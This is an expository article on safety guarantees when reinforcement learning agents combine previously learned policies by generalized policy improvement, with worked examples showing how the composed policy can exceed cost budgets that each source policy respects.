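# Safety guarantees when agents combine previously learned policies for new objectives

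## What does it mean to reuse learned policies for a new objective, and what would make the result safe?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a piece of control software, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. The resulting behaviour suits one objective. When the objective changes, engineers can retrain the agent or combine behaviours it has already learned into one that suits the new objective. Most research on combining behaviours focuses on how much reward the result earns. Safety is a separate question, because even if each learned behaviour respects a limit, such as one on collisions or energy use, the combined behaviour may not.

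Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach four goals, with one learned behaviour per goal. They then chose a new goal and marked a danger zone, without retraining the behaviours. When the arm combined its four behaviours based on reward alone, it failed 85% of the time. A modified rule that also penalised each behaviour for its exposure to the zone greatly reduced the failure rate, but the arm still failed 26% of the time and ended somewhat farther from its goal.

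Chehade and colleagues avoid training a fifth behaviour because, they say, retraining is expensive, slow, and sometimes off limits once a system is in use. In an experiment on a similar arm, *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allowed 100,000 steps of practice per goal. Constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm that learns under safety limits without reusing anything, needed about 350,000 steps to reach a safe policy, and exploratory steps themselves cause failures. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) gives the example of traffic signals, where the intersections and signal phases stay the same every day while the goal shifts between peak and off-peak hours. A main road may also call for different priorities from a side road at the same moment.

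In their overview *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare a stock of learned behaviours to a software library, which spares programmers from writing every routine again. They also note that a ready-made skill for opening doors saves the agent from relearning motor control, but may fail on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

### Policies, values and libraries

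At each time step the agent is in a state, which for the arm consists of the angles and speeds of its joints. It takes an action (here a choice of torque at each joint), receives a reward, and passes to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In the standard formulation, which Klissarov and colleagues set out, the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards:

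$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight by about two thirds.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. An agent that combines policies may well break this last condition by switching to a different policy at the next step.

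A source policy is one the agent learned earlier for another objective and kept for reuse. The library is the set of available source policies, and the composed policy is the result of combining them with little or no further training. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) states the usual assumption that the old and new tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, as when a robot arm with the same motors and weight is given a new goal.

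### Four ways to combine policies

The arm chose its actions using generalized policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the agent evaluates every available action under each source policy, according to the new objective, and takes the action with the highest value.

Another approach runs behaviours in sequence. An option is a reusable behaviour with a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a rule for stopping. A higher-level policy decides which option runs next, so a robot might first reach the stairs and then descend them. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) explains why sequencing differs from value comparison, although the two can look alike from outside. Suppose one reward signal rewards behaviour A and another rewards behaviour B. An agent that maximises the sum of the two signals gets the most reward where it can do A and B together, whereas a higher-level policy that chooses between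 A and B does one at a time.

Tasks can also be combined logically. *Compositional planning in Markov decision processes* (2018) expresses each task as a formula of the form "stay out of the unsafe states until you reach region 1", then builds a policy for "region 1 or region 2" from the policies for each region. These methods overlap, since that paper treats its separate policies as options.

Finally, an agent can blend the outputs of several policies by averaging them, adding them or taking a vote, and then act on the result. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a robot adds the action values of two policies to move to a target while avoiding an obstacle. The sum is generally not the true action value of the combined task. The paper bounds the resulting loss by the difference between the two policies, so the approximation is good where they agree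 and of little use where they differ greatly.

### Three ways to state a limit

To write down a safety requirement, researchers usually add a cost to the problem and keep it apart from the reward. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The agent maximises its expected return subject to a budget $d$ on expected cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

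Some papers set a lower bound on safety instead of an upper bound on cost. Feng and colleagues assign a utility to being safe and require its expected discounted total to reach a threshold. The two constraints are equivalent when the utility at each step is 1 minus the cost. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of 10, so requiring a discounted cost of at most 1 is the same as requiring a discounted utility of at least 9.

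*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a constraint. Three kinds of statement matter most for reusing policies.

| Kind of statement | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget constraint | The expected total cost is at most $d$ | A car's average energy use per trip stays within its battery charge |
| Chance constraint | The probability of any unsafe state during a run is at most $\delta$ | An arm enters a danger zone in at most 1 run out of 100 |
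| State-wise constraint | The cost stays under its limit at every step, with certainty | A car never exceeds the speed limit of the road it is on |

The battery example comes from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and it also shows the weakness of a budget on an average. If a battery holds 100 units and half of all trips use 50 while the other half need 130, the average is 90 and the budget holds, but the battery runs out on half the trips. A driver wants the total to stay within the charge on every trip, which Wachi and colleagues list as a separate constraint. They also show that it reduces to a state-wise constraint if the agent tracks the remaining charge. For example, a car that has used 70 of its 100 units may use at most 30 on the next step. A policy that does not take the remaining charge as an input cannot apply that rule.

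A budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can imply a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than that expected number. A policy that averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore has a violation in at most 1% of runs. A chance constraint does not imply the same budget, since a policy that goes wrong in 1 run out of 100 but then stays unsafe for 50 steps averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run. If costs are discounted, the budget no longer implies the chance constraint either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an unsafe step at time 50 adds only about 0.005 to the discounted cost, so a policy that is certain to take that one unsafe step still meets a discounted budget of 0.01. The result in Wachi and colleagues therefore requires undiscounted costs.

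State-wise constraints are the strictest of the three. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes them as a hard limit on cost at every step, whereas a CMDP limits the total cost. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, an arm's workspace contains six unsafe circles, and two of the four training goals and four of the eight test goals lie at the centre of a circle. A state-wise ban on the circles would make those goals unreachable. Under a limit on total cost, the arm may enter a circle, but each step inside adds to the total. That may be acceptable if the circle represents a patch of rough ground, but surely not if it represents a person's hand.

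### Safe from which starting states?

Whether a policy is safe depends on the state it starts from, which the phrase "a safe policy" leaves out. In a CMDP, the expected cost is usually an average over a distribution of starting states, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) objects that this allows particular states to be unsafe. Suppose an agent starts nine times in ten on open ground, where its policy incurs no cost, and one time in ten beside a ledge, where it incurs a cost of 8. The average cost is 0.8, which satisfies a budget of 1, even though the cost from the ledge is eight times the budget.

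State-wise limits raise a similar difficulty. A car 20 metres from a wall has not hit anything, but if it needs 30 metres to stop, it can no longer avoid a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a state within the limits is unsafe if it must lead to a violation later, and that a meaningful definition of safety has to cover all future time under a particular controller.

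Control engineers meet this requirement with an invariant set, a set of states that a given policy never leaves once inside. To check a candidate set, they test whether following the policy from any state in the set leads only to states in the set. If the set also lies within the permitted states, every run that starts in it is safe, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains. The same kind of set can be the basis of a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to a violation.

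*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) distinguishes this from a control-invariant set, where at least one choice of control keeps the state inside. A traffic lane on a bend is control-invariant for a car at moderate speed because a careful driver can stay in it, but it is not invariant under a policy that accelerates into the bend. The distinction matters for composed policies because control invariance shows only that safe behaviour is possible, not that any particular policy, composed or otherwise, behaves safely.

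A complete safety claim specifies a policy, a constraint and a set of starting states. Combining policies produces a new policy, which changes the states the agent visits. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that an agent using their method, which switches between source policies from state to state, may distribute its time across states differently from every source policy. Testing each source policy on its own may therefore provide little evidence about the states the composed policy visits.

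### The question, and a weaker claim under the same name

Suppose every source policy in a library satisfies a constraint from every starting state in some set. What conditions on the constraint, the combination rule and the environment ensure that the composed policy also satisfies it from those states?

The arm with the late danger zone does not test this, because its source policies were learned before anyone had marked the zone and so had no safety with respect to it that a combination could lose. An example from Gimelfarb and colleagues comes closer. In a grid with two types of trap, they computed two source policies, each optimal for a risk-averse agent, meaning one that accepts a lower average return in exchange for less variance. Both types of trap carried a penalty of 20 in the first source task and no penalty in the second. In the new task, only one type carried the penalty of 20.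 When the agent compared its source policies by average return, the composed policy missed the best risk-averse route, although both sources were risk-averse. When it compared them by a risk-averse measure, it found that route. So risk aversion in the source policies does not by itself carry over to the composed policy. But one of the two policies came from a task where traps were harmless, so the sources never shared a constraint. Variance is also a doubtful measure of danger, as Chehade and colleagues point out, because in a deterministic environment the return may not vary at all even when the path runs through a hazard.

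Feng and colleagues' arm experiment fits the question better because the six circles are present in both training and testing, and only the goal moves. They conclude that plain GPI does not guarantee that the composed policy will obey the constraints.

Readers of this literature will nevertheless find theorems that call a composition "safe", and many of them concern something else. Zhao and Li define a rule of combination as safe if, for every new objective $w$ under consideration and every state $s$, the composed policy $\pi$ earns at least as much as the best source policy $\pi_k$:

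$$V_w^{\pi}(s) \ge \max_k V_w^{\pi_k}(s)$$

This inequality does not include cost. If two source policies earn 6 and 7 on a new objective and never enter a danger zone, a composed policy that earns 9 by cutting through the zone is safe by this definition, while one that earns 5 and stays out is unsafe. The definition makes sense for its purpose, since an operator who swaps in a composed policy wants some assurance that performance will not drop. The two meanings of safety coincide if the new reward is the negative of the cost, because earning at least as much reward as the best source policy then means incurring no more cost than the one with the lowest cost. If the reward also includes a bonus for reaching a goal, extra reward can offset extra cost, and the inequality no longer limits the cost.

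## How does generalized policy improvement work, and what does it guarantee?

For a single agent that combines its policies by GPI, the inequality in Zhao and Li's definition of safety is a theorem. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues proved it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They wanted an agent to do well on a new reward before practising on it, an aim unrelated to hazards. To do this, the agent needs a way to calculate, with little computation, what each old policy would earn under the new reward, and a rule for choosing actions based on those figures.

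### Pricing an old policy under a new reward

A feature is a quantity that the agent can measure at every step, such as the distance it has just covered or the weight of what it has just picked up. Let $\phi$ be the list of a step's $d$ features and $w$ a list of $d$ weights. The method assumes that the reward is their weighted sum:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

A new objective is then a new $w$. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes and sells several goods, where the weights are the prices. The production line stays much the same while the prices change.

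The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big]$$

Because $w$ is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum, and the action value is a dot product:

$$Q_w^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1}^\top w\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

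The successor features $\psi^\pi$ depend on the policy and the environment, and the weights $w$ depend only on the objective. The agent can therefore learn $\psi^\pi$ once, store it with the policy, and evaluate the policy under any later $w$ without running it again.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commute. One route to the office has length 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. An agent that has already eaten might put a weight of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food, which makes the route worth −6 + 3 = −3. When the agent is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1, and the same three stored numbers make the route worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2.

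Successor features obey the same recursive equation as ordinary action values, with each feature in place of the reward, so standard value-learning algorithms can learn them. This requires $d$ predictions per policy instead of one. The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which has one feature for each state, so each successor feature is a discounted count of visits to that state.

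### The rule at work

Given a library $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and a new weight vector $w$, GPI chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_k Q_w^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

Suppose a recycling robot passes bins A, B and C in that order and has time to collect either the metal or the glass at each. Bins A and C each hold 4 kg of metal and 1 kg of glass, while bin B holds 1 kg of metal and 4 kg of glass. The two features are the kilograms of metal and of glass collected at each step, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

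The library contains two policies. The metal policy always takes metal and was learned when buyers paid only for metal. The glass policy always takes glass and was learned when buyers paid only for glass. Starting at bin A, the metal policy collects a discounted total of 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.14 kg of metal and no glass. The glass policy collects a discounted total of 5.41 kg of glass and no metal. A new buyer pays 1 per kilogram for either material, so $w = (1, 1)$, and the metal policy is worth 8.14 and the glass policy 5.41.

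To choose an action, the robot needs the value of each action followed by each source policy:

| Bin | Action now | Value if the metal policy follows | Value if the glass policy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take metal | 8.14 | 8.41 |
| A | Take glass | 5.14 | 5.41 |
| B | Take metal | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| B | Take glass | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| C | Take metal | 4 | 4 |
| C | Take glass | 1 | 1 |

At bin A the highest value is 8.41, for taking metal and then following the glass policy, so the robot takes metal. At bin B it compares all the options again and finds the highest value is 7.6, for taking glass and then following the metal policy, so it takes glass. At bin C it takes metal. The robot earns 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84, which is more than either source policy earns. The total also exceeds the 8.41 calculated at bin A, because the robot took metal at bin C instead of following the glass policy.

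### Why the composed policy earns at least as much as the best source

Assume for now that the agent knows every action value exactly, and drop $w$ from the notation. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the largest of the source policies' values for action $a$ in state $s$, so that the composed policy $\pi$ always takes the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$. For any state $s$, action $a$ and source policy $\pi_k$, with $s'$ as the next state,

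$$
\begin{aligned}
r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\max}(s',\pi(s'))\big]
&= r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\big] \\
&\ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\max}(s',\pi_k(s'))\big] \\
&\ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi_k}(s',\pi_k(s'))\big] \\
&= Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of the composed policy. The second holds because the best action has at least as high a value as the action $\pi_k$ would take, and the third because the largest source value is at least as high as the value under $\pi_k$. The last line is the definition of an action value. Since this holds for every source policy, the expression at the top left is at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$.

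That expression is the value of taking $a$, making one choice by GPI, and then following whichever source policy had the highest value for that choice. So adding one GPI choice never lowers the value. Repeating the argument adds a second choice, then a third, and so on. After $n$ repetitions, whatever the agent does later carries a weight of only about $\gamma^n$, so the value converges to that of an agent that makes every choice by GPI:

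$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_k Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

In the recycling example, one repetition raises the value of taking metal at bin A from 8.41 to 4 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 10.84.

To turn this into a statement about states, put in the action that the composed policy takes:

$$V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge \max_a Q_{\max}(s,a) \ge Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi_k(s)) = V^{\pi_k}(s)$$

With only one policy in the library, the generalized policy improvement theorem reduces to Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem, which Barreto and colleagues set out to generalize.

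The theorem does not guarantee that the composed policy is optimal. In the commute example, a hungry agent does best to visit café A, then café B, then the office. The agent finds this route with GPI if one of its source policies already goes from café A to café B. Barreto and colleagues explain that without such a policy, the agent would never connect the two cafés.

### What errors and unfamiliar tasks cost

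A real agent usually has estimates of its action values. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the guarantee weakens to

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_k Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent can overrate the action it takes by $\epsilon$ and underrate a better one by $\epsilon$, so it can lose up to $2\epsilon$. It may repeat the mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of those losses is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent can lose up to 2 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 20 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

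This bound covers the worst case and is often very pessimistic. In the recycling example, the better material leads by 3 at every bin, so errors below 1.5 would not change any choice. Yet for errors of that size the formula allows a loss of up to 30, nearly three times what the robot can earn in total. However, taking a maximum favours overestimates, and a larger library has more of them to pick from. Barreto and colleagues address this by continuing to update the successor features of whichever source policy has the highest estimated value.

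A second theorem in the same paper compares the composed policy with the best possible policy for the new task. If each source policy $\pi_k$ is optimal for its own weights $w_k$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of any feature vector, then

$$Q_w^*(s,a) - Q_w^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_k \lVert w - w_k \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

An agent should therefore do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one. For the recycling robot, $\phi_{\max}$ is 4 and the nearest old task is at distance 1, so the loss could be at most 80, but the robot's actual loss is zero. The bound is more useful for comparing libraries than for predicting performance. Barreto and colleagues suggest using it to save memory by storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already in the library.

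In experiments, the method did far better than the bounds guarantee. Across 250 tasks, one agent collected objects in four rooms, with the objects' rewards changing every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which roughly doubled the return of learning each task from scratch. A simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 targets also improved on the other 8.

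In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) extended the second theorem to rewards that are not exactly linear in the features. They added the largest gap between the true reward and its linear approximation to the terms inside the brackets. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a gap of 0.05 per step raises the bound on the loss by 2. They also showed that the rewards of old tasks can serve as the features, so engineers don't have to design features by hand. A policy's successor features are then its ordinary action values on each of those tasks.

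### What the theorem takes for granted

The environment must behave as it did when the agent learned its successor features. For example, a robot with a worn motor covers less ground than its successor features predict, so the dot product estimates the value of behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Zhao and Li add that there must be a single decision maker, because teammates who recombine their own policies change the environment each agent faces.

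The proof above does not assume linear rewards. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that GPI and successor features are separate ideas. An agent that evaluates its source policies on the new task in some other way gets the same guarantee. But without known features and a linear reward, it has to evaluate each policy afresh, and Barreto and colleagues concede that it might then be better to learn the new task directly.

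Accuracy is the hardest premise to check because the error $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that no source policy visits and for which the agent has little or no data. Tests on sampled states can show that the typical error is small, but they cannot establish the maximum in a continuous state space. For a neural network, the guarantee that allows for error therefore usually describes how losses would scale with $\epsilon$, without giving a number that an engineer could certify.

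### Which policies should be in the library?

The theorem holds for any library of policies, but a guarantee of doing no worse than the best of them is of little use if they are all bad. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) asked which tasks an agent should practise so that GPI gives an optimal policy for every weight vector.

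Their answer is a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible $w$. GPI over this set is optimal because the composed policy is at least as good as the best source policy, which is already optimal. They consider weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Scaling all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change how policies rank, but the signs matter, so a feature that some tasks reward and others penalise has to appear twice, once with its sign reversed.

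Their algorithm extends an older method called optimistic linear support. It builds the set by starting with the tasks that put all the weight on one feature. The value of each learned policy is a straight-line function of the weights, and the best value in the library is the upper edge of these lines, with a corner wherever the best policy changes. By a theorem from 1988, the library's largest shortfall always lies at a corner, so the agent needs to practise only corner tasks. The algorithm computes an optimistic limit on how much each corner could improve, starts with the corner that has the highest limit, and stops when no corner can improve.

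The recycling robot's initial tasks give the metal and glass policies. With weight $m$ on metal and $1-m$ on glass, the two policies have values $8.14m$ and $5.41(1-m)$, which are equal at a corner near $m = 0.4$. Each policy earns about 3.25 there, while the best policy, which takes metal, glass and metal, earns about 5.05. Adding that policy creates new corners at $m = 0.2$ and $m = 0.8$. The best policy in the library is already optimal at both, so the algorithm stops with three policies.

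GPI can often work with fewer policies. With only the metal and glass policies, the recycling robot chooses optimally for every $m$, because what it takes from one bin has no effect on the next. In a less trivial case, where a simulated submarine searches a grid for treasure, Alegre and colleagues found that GPI recovered the complete coverage set from three learned policies. In a robot arm task with neural networks, their algorithm solved the problem after learning five policies, while other ways of choosing practice tasks had still not solved it after about three times as many further rounds.

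When the set is incomplete, the loss from GPI is at most the shortfall of the best single source policy, and at most the distance bound for the least favourable task. These values are averages over starting states, so a set can count as complete and still perform poorly from a rare starting state.

### From a library to a policy for any reward

In 2020 *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, by Barreto and colleagues, presented the method to a general scientific audience in *PNAS*. By then researchers had begun to replace the finite library with a single network. In 2018 Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced universal successor features, in which the network takes the weight vector as input and produces the successor features of the policy that is optimal for those weights. Given a new reward, the agent finds the weights that fit it best and runs the corresponding policy,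 without searching a library.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe a further step called forward-backward representations, which require no features in advance. The agent learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product approximates how often each policy in a family will visit each state in future:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

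Here $M$ is the discounted expected number of visits to $s'$, $\rho$ is the share of the training data at $s'$, and $z$ is a vector that labels the policy. For a new reward $r$, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over the data to obtain $z$, then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If the approximation is exact, this policy is optimal for any reward, but exactness in a continuous space generally requires infinitely many dimensions. Touati and colleagues note that with finitely many dimensions, optimality holds only for rewards that are linear in $B$, much as with successor features.

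The method was tested on 13 simulated maze and locomotion tasks, all in deterministic environments. Without training on the task rewards, it reached on average 81% of the score of an agent that had trained on the same data with the rewards supplied.

Researchers now call such systems behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model that, for a given dynamical system, produces near-optimal policies for any reward with little or no additional computation. This definition still assumes fixed dynamics. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) traces their development from successor features through forward-backward representations to recent models that control humanoid robots.

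A policy retrieved in this way does not necessarily have the GPI guarantee. If the agent runs the policy for its inferred $z$ without comparing it with any other, the source policies' returns provide no lower bound on its return. Its performance then depends on how accurate the model is and how well the model represents the new reward. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the option of applying GPI to a set of retrieved policies.

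The second of these is a known weak point. The usual method fits the reward by ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error over the data. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that common states then dominate the fit, and rare states with high rewards may receive the wrong value. The same problem applies to rare penalties. Suppose a hazard with a reward of −100 has the same features as nine harmless states with a reward of 0, and all ten are equally common in the data. Least squares assigns −10 to each, which is a tenth of the hazard's true penalty.

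Tu and colleagues adjusted the fit to keep high-reward and low-reward states apart, which raised scores on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with dense rewards. In one large maze, however, the success rate of a forward-backward model fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. The models themselves are also hard to train. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the usual ways of estimating future visits cause various training problems, and that a simpler alternative tends to make the representations of different states too similar unless the training objective includes an extra term to prevent it.

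*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources of error in a grid of 104 states, small enough to compute each error exactly. GPI with successor features had the smallest approximation error, since it fits each source policy separately. But its loss from having too few policies grew as features were added and the number of policies stayed fixed. Universal successor features avoided that loss but had larger approximation errors. Total error was similar for all the methods, so there is little reason to think the newer models have made the older guarantee obsolete.

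### One scalar reward

The GPI theorem compares policies by their expected discounted return under a single weight vector $w$. An agent can learn to avoid something if $w$ penalises it. In a grid experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent had one policy that sought coffee and another that sought food. Given a new objective that rewarded coffee and penalised food, it used GPI to steer around the food, although it had never trained to avoid anything. The theorem guaranteed only that its expected return would be no lower than that of the better of the two policies, neither of which had been trained to avoid food.

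The theorem does not cover a cost kept separate from the reward. Suppose the recycling robot needs a different gripper for each material. Neither source policy ever changes grippers between bins, but the composed policy does so twice, and it is still guaranteed to earn at least 8.14. Some researchers have therefore changed the rule to include such a cost.

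## How can the combined policy break a limit that every source policy respects?

GPI compares source policies by reward alone, so it does nothing to keep a separate cost within its budget. As Feng and colleagues point out, the best policy in a CMDP depends on the constraint as well as the reward. An agent that ignores the constraint can combine risks that its source policies took separately, or take a risk that none of them would take.

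### Two roads and a budget of 1

Suppose a delivery robot comes to two busy roads, one after the other. At each road it can cross to collect a parcel, which is risky and costs 1, or stay on the pavement, which is safe and costs 0. The budget for the whole trip is 1. The trip is short, so there is no discounting.

Objective A gives a reward of 1 for the parcel across the first road, and objective B gives a reward of 1 for the parcel across the second. Policy A crosses only the first road, and policy B crosses only the second. Each policy has a cost of 1, which is within the budget. If the robot starts at the second road, policy A has a cost of 0 and policy B has a cost of 1, so both still meet the budget.

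A new objective pays 1 for each parcel. The action values are:

| Road | Action now | Value if policy A follows | Value if policy B follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cross (cost 1) | 1 | 2 |
| First | Stay (cost 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Cross (cost 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Stay (cost 0) | 0 | 0 |

At the first road, crossing and then following policy B has the highest value, 2, so the robot crosses. At the second road, crossing is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so it crosses again. The robot earns 2 and incurs a cost of 2, twice the budget.

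The GPI theorem still holds, because it guarantees a return of at least 1, which is what each source policy earns, and the robot earns 2. But every parcel costs 1 to collect, so no policy within the budget can earn more than 1 on average, and the robot earns the extra reward only by breaking the limit.

The value of 2 is for a plan that neither source policy follows. Policy B can cross the second road and stay within the limit because it stays on the pavement at the first. The robot also crosses the second road, but without staying on the pavement at the first.

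Checking the predicted cost at each road would not reliably prevent this. At the first road, the check would reject crossing and then following policy B, at a cost of 2, but accept crossing and then following policy A, at a cost of 1. At the second road, it would accept another crossing because it counts only future cost, which is again 1, even though the robot has already used up its budget.

In an ordinary decision problem, the past doesn't matter in this way. Bellman's principle of optimality implies that a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal from every state it reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses Haviv's example of a constrained problem where this fails. The paper recovers part of the principle by tracking how much of the constraint's slack the agent has used on the way to each state.

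*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how much that record can help an agent when the running total must never exceed the budget. In its example, one step costs either nothing or the whole budget, with equal probability, and the next step offers a prize that costs the whole budget. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the prize half the time, but one that doesn't must always refuse it because taking it might exceed the budget.

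Adding the running total to the robot's state would supply the missing information, but GPI would still not use it, because the new objective gives the same reward for a parcel whether or not any budget remains.

### More roads, or only two policies

With $n$ roads and $n$ policies, where policy $k$ crosses only road $k$, each source policy still has a cost of 1. Suppose the new objective gives a reward of 1 for every parcel. At any road before the last, crossing and then following a policy that crosses a later road is worth 2, while staying is worth at most 1. At the last road, crossing is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. The robot therefore crosses every road, for a total cost of $n$, which is ten times its budget when there are ten roads.

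The cost can also grow when the library stays the same size. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) studies a relative of GPI called max-following, in which the agent takes the action of whichever source policy has the highest value in the current state. In one example, there are three states in a row and two policies, one that always goes right and one that always goes left. Each move to a neighbouring state gives a reward of 1, so either policy earns at most 2 before it reaches an end and stops earning. A max-following agent turns round at each end and earns 1 at every step.

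Hussing and colleagues use the example to show that the gain from combining policies can be arbitrarily large. If each move also costs 1, the same example shows that the added cost can be very large too. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each source policy costs at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from any starting state. GPI keeps the agent moving as well, since waiting at an end only delays the next reward, and the discounted cost is

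$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

No policy could incur a cost above 10 in this environment. So although both source policies stay within a budget of 1.9 from every state, this places no useful limit on the composed policy's cost.

Barreto and colleagues observe that GPI strictly improves on every source policy when no single one is best in all states. The agent then does better by switching between policies, but switching also lets it accumulate costs from several of them in one run.

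### A shortcut that no source policy takes

Now suppose the robot is at a junction where it can reach its destination by a north path, a south path or a shortcut across a railway line. The shortcut incurs a cost of 1, and the two paths incur none. The library contains one policy for the north path and one for the south path, so no source policy incurs a cost. A new objective rewards speed, with a reward of 1 for the north path, 2 for the south path and 5 for the shortcut.

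An action value is defined for every action, including those the policy would never choose. GPI compares all of these values, and *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explicitly writes the maximum over the whole action set. The shortcut takes the robot straight to its destination, so taking it has a value of 5 under either source policy. The robot takes the shortcut and incurs a cost of 1.

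The robot makes only one decision, so switching between policies does not cause this failure. A library containing only the south policy would give the same result. With one policy, GPI is ordinary policy improvement, so even a single safe policy can become unsafe when an agent improves it for a new reward. Training the source policies under a strict ban on crossing the railway would not prevent the failure, because the ban shaped their actions but is not part of the new reward.

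In practice the robot may misjudge the shortcut's value because its source policies never crossed the railway. It might stay off the railway by luck if it underestimates that value, but it will cross if its estimate is accurate.

### Allowing only the source policies' actions

An obvious remedy is to let the agent choose only actions that at least one source policy would take in its current state. Max-following already works this way. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, Liu and Ahmad (2023) similarly draw candidate actions from the source policies, because their simulated robots choose from a continuous range of actions, which is too many to compare.

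The restriction preserves the reward guarantee. The proof of the GPI theorem requires the chosen action to have at least as high a value as every source policy's action, and all of those actions are still available. At the junction, the robot now compares only the north and south paths. It takes the south path and earns 2 at no cost, giving up the 3 extra units of reward available only by crossing the railway.

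The restriction doesn't help at the two roads. Policy A crosses the first road and policy B crosses the second, so the restriction allows crossing at both, and the robot again incurs a cost of 2. It doesn't help in the three-state example either, because one policy goes left and the other goes right in every state.

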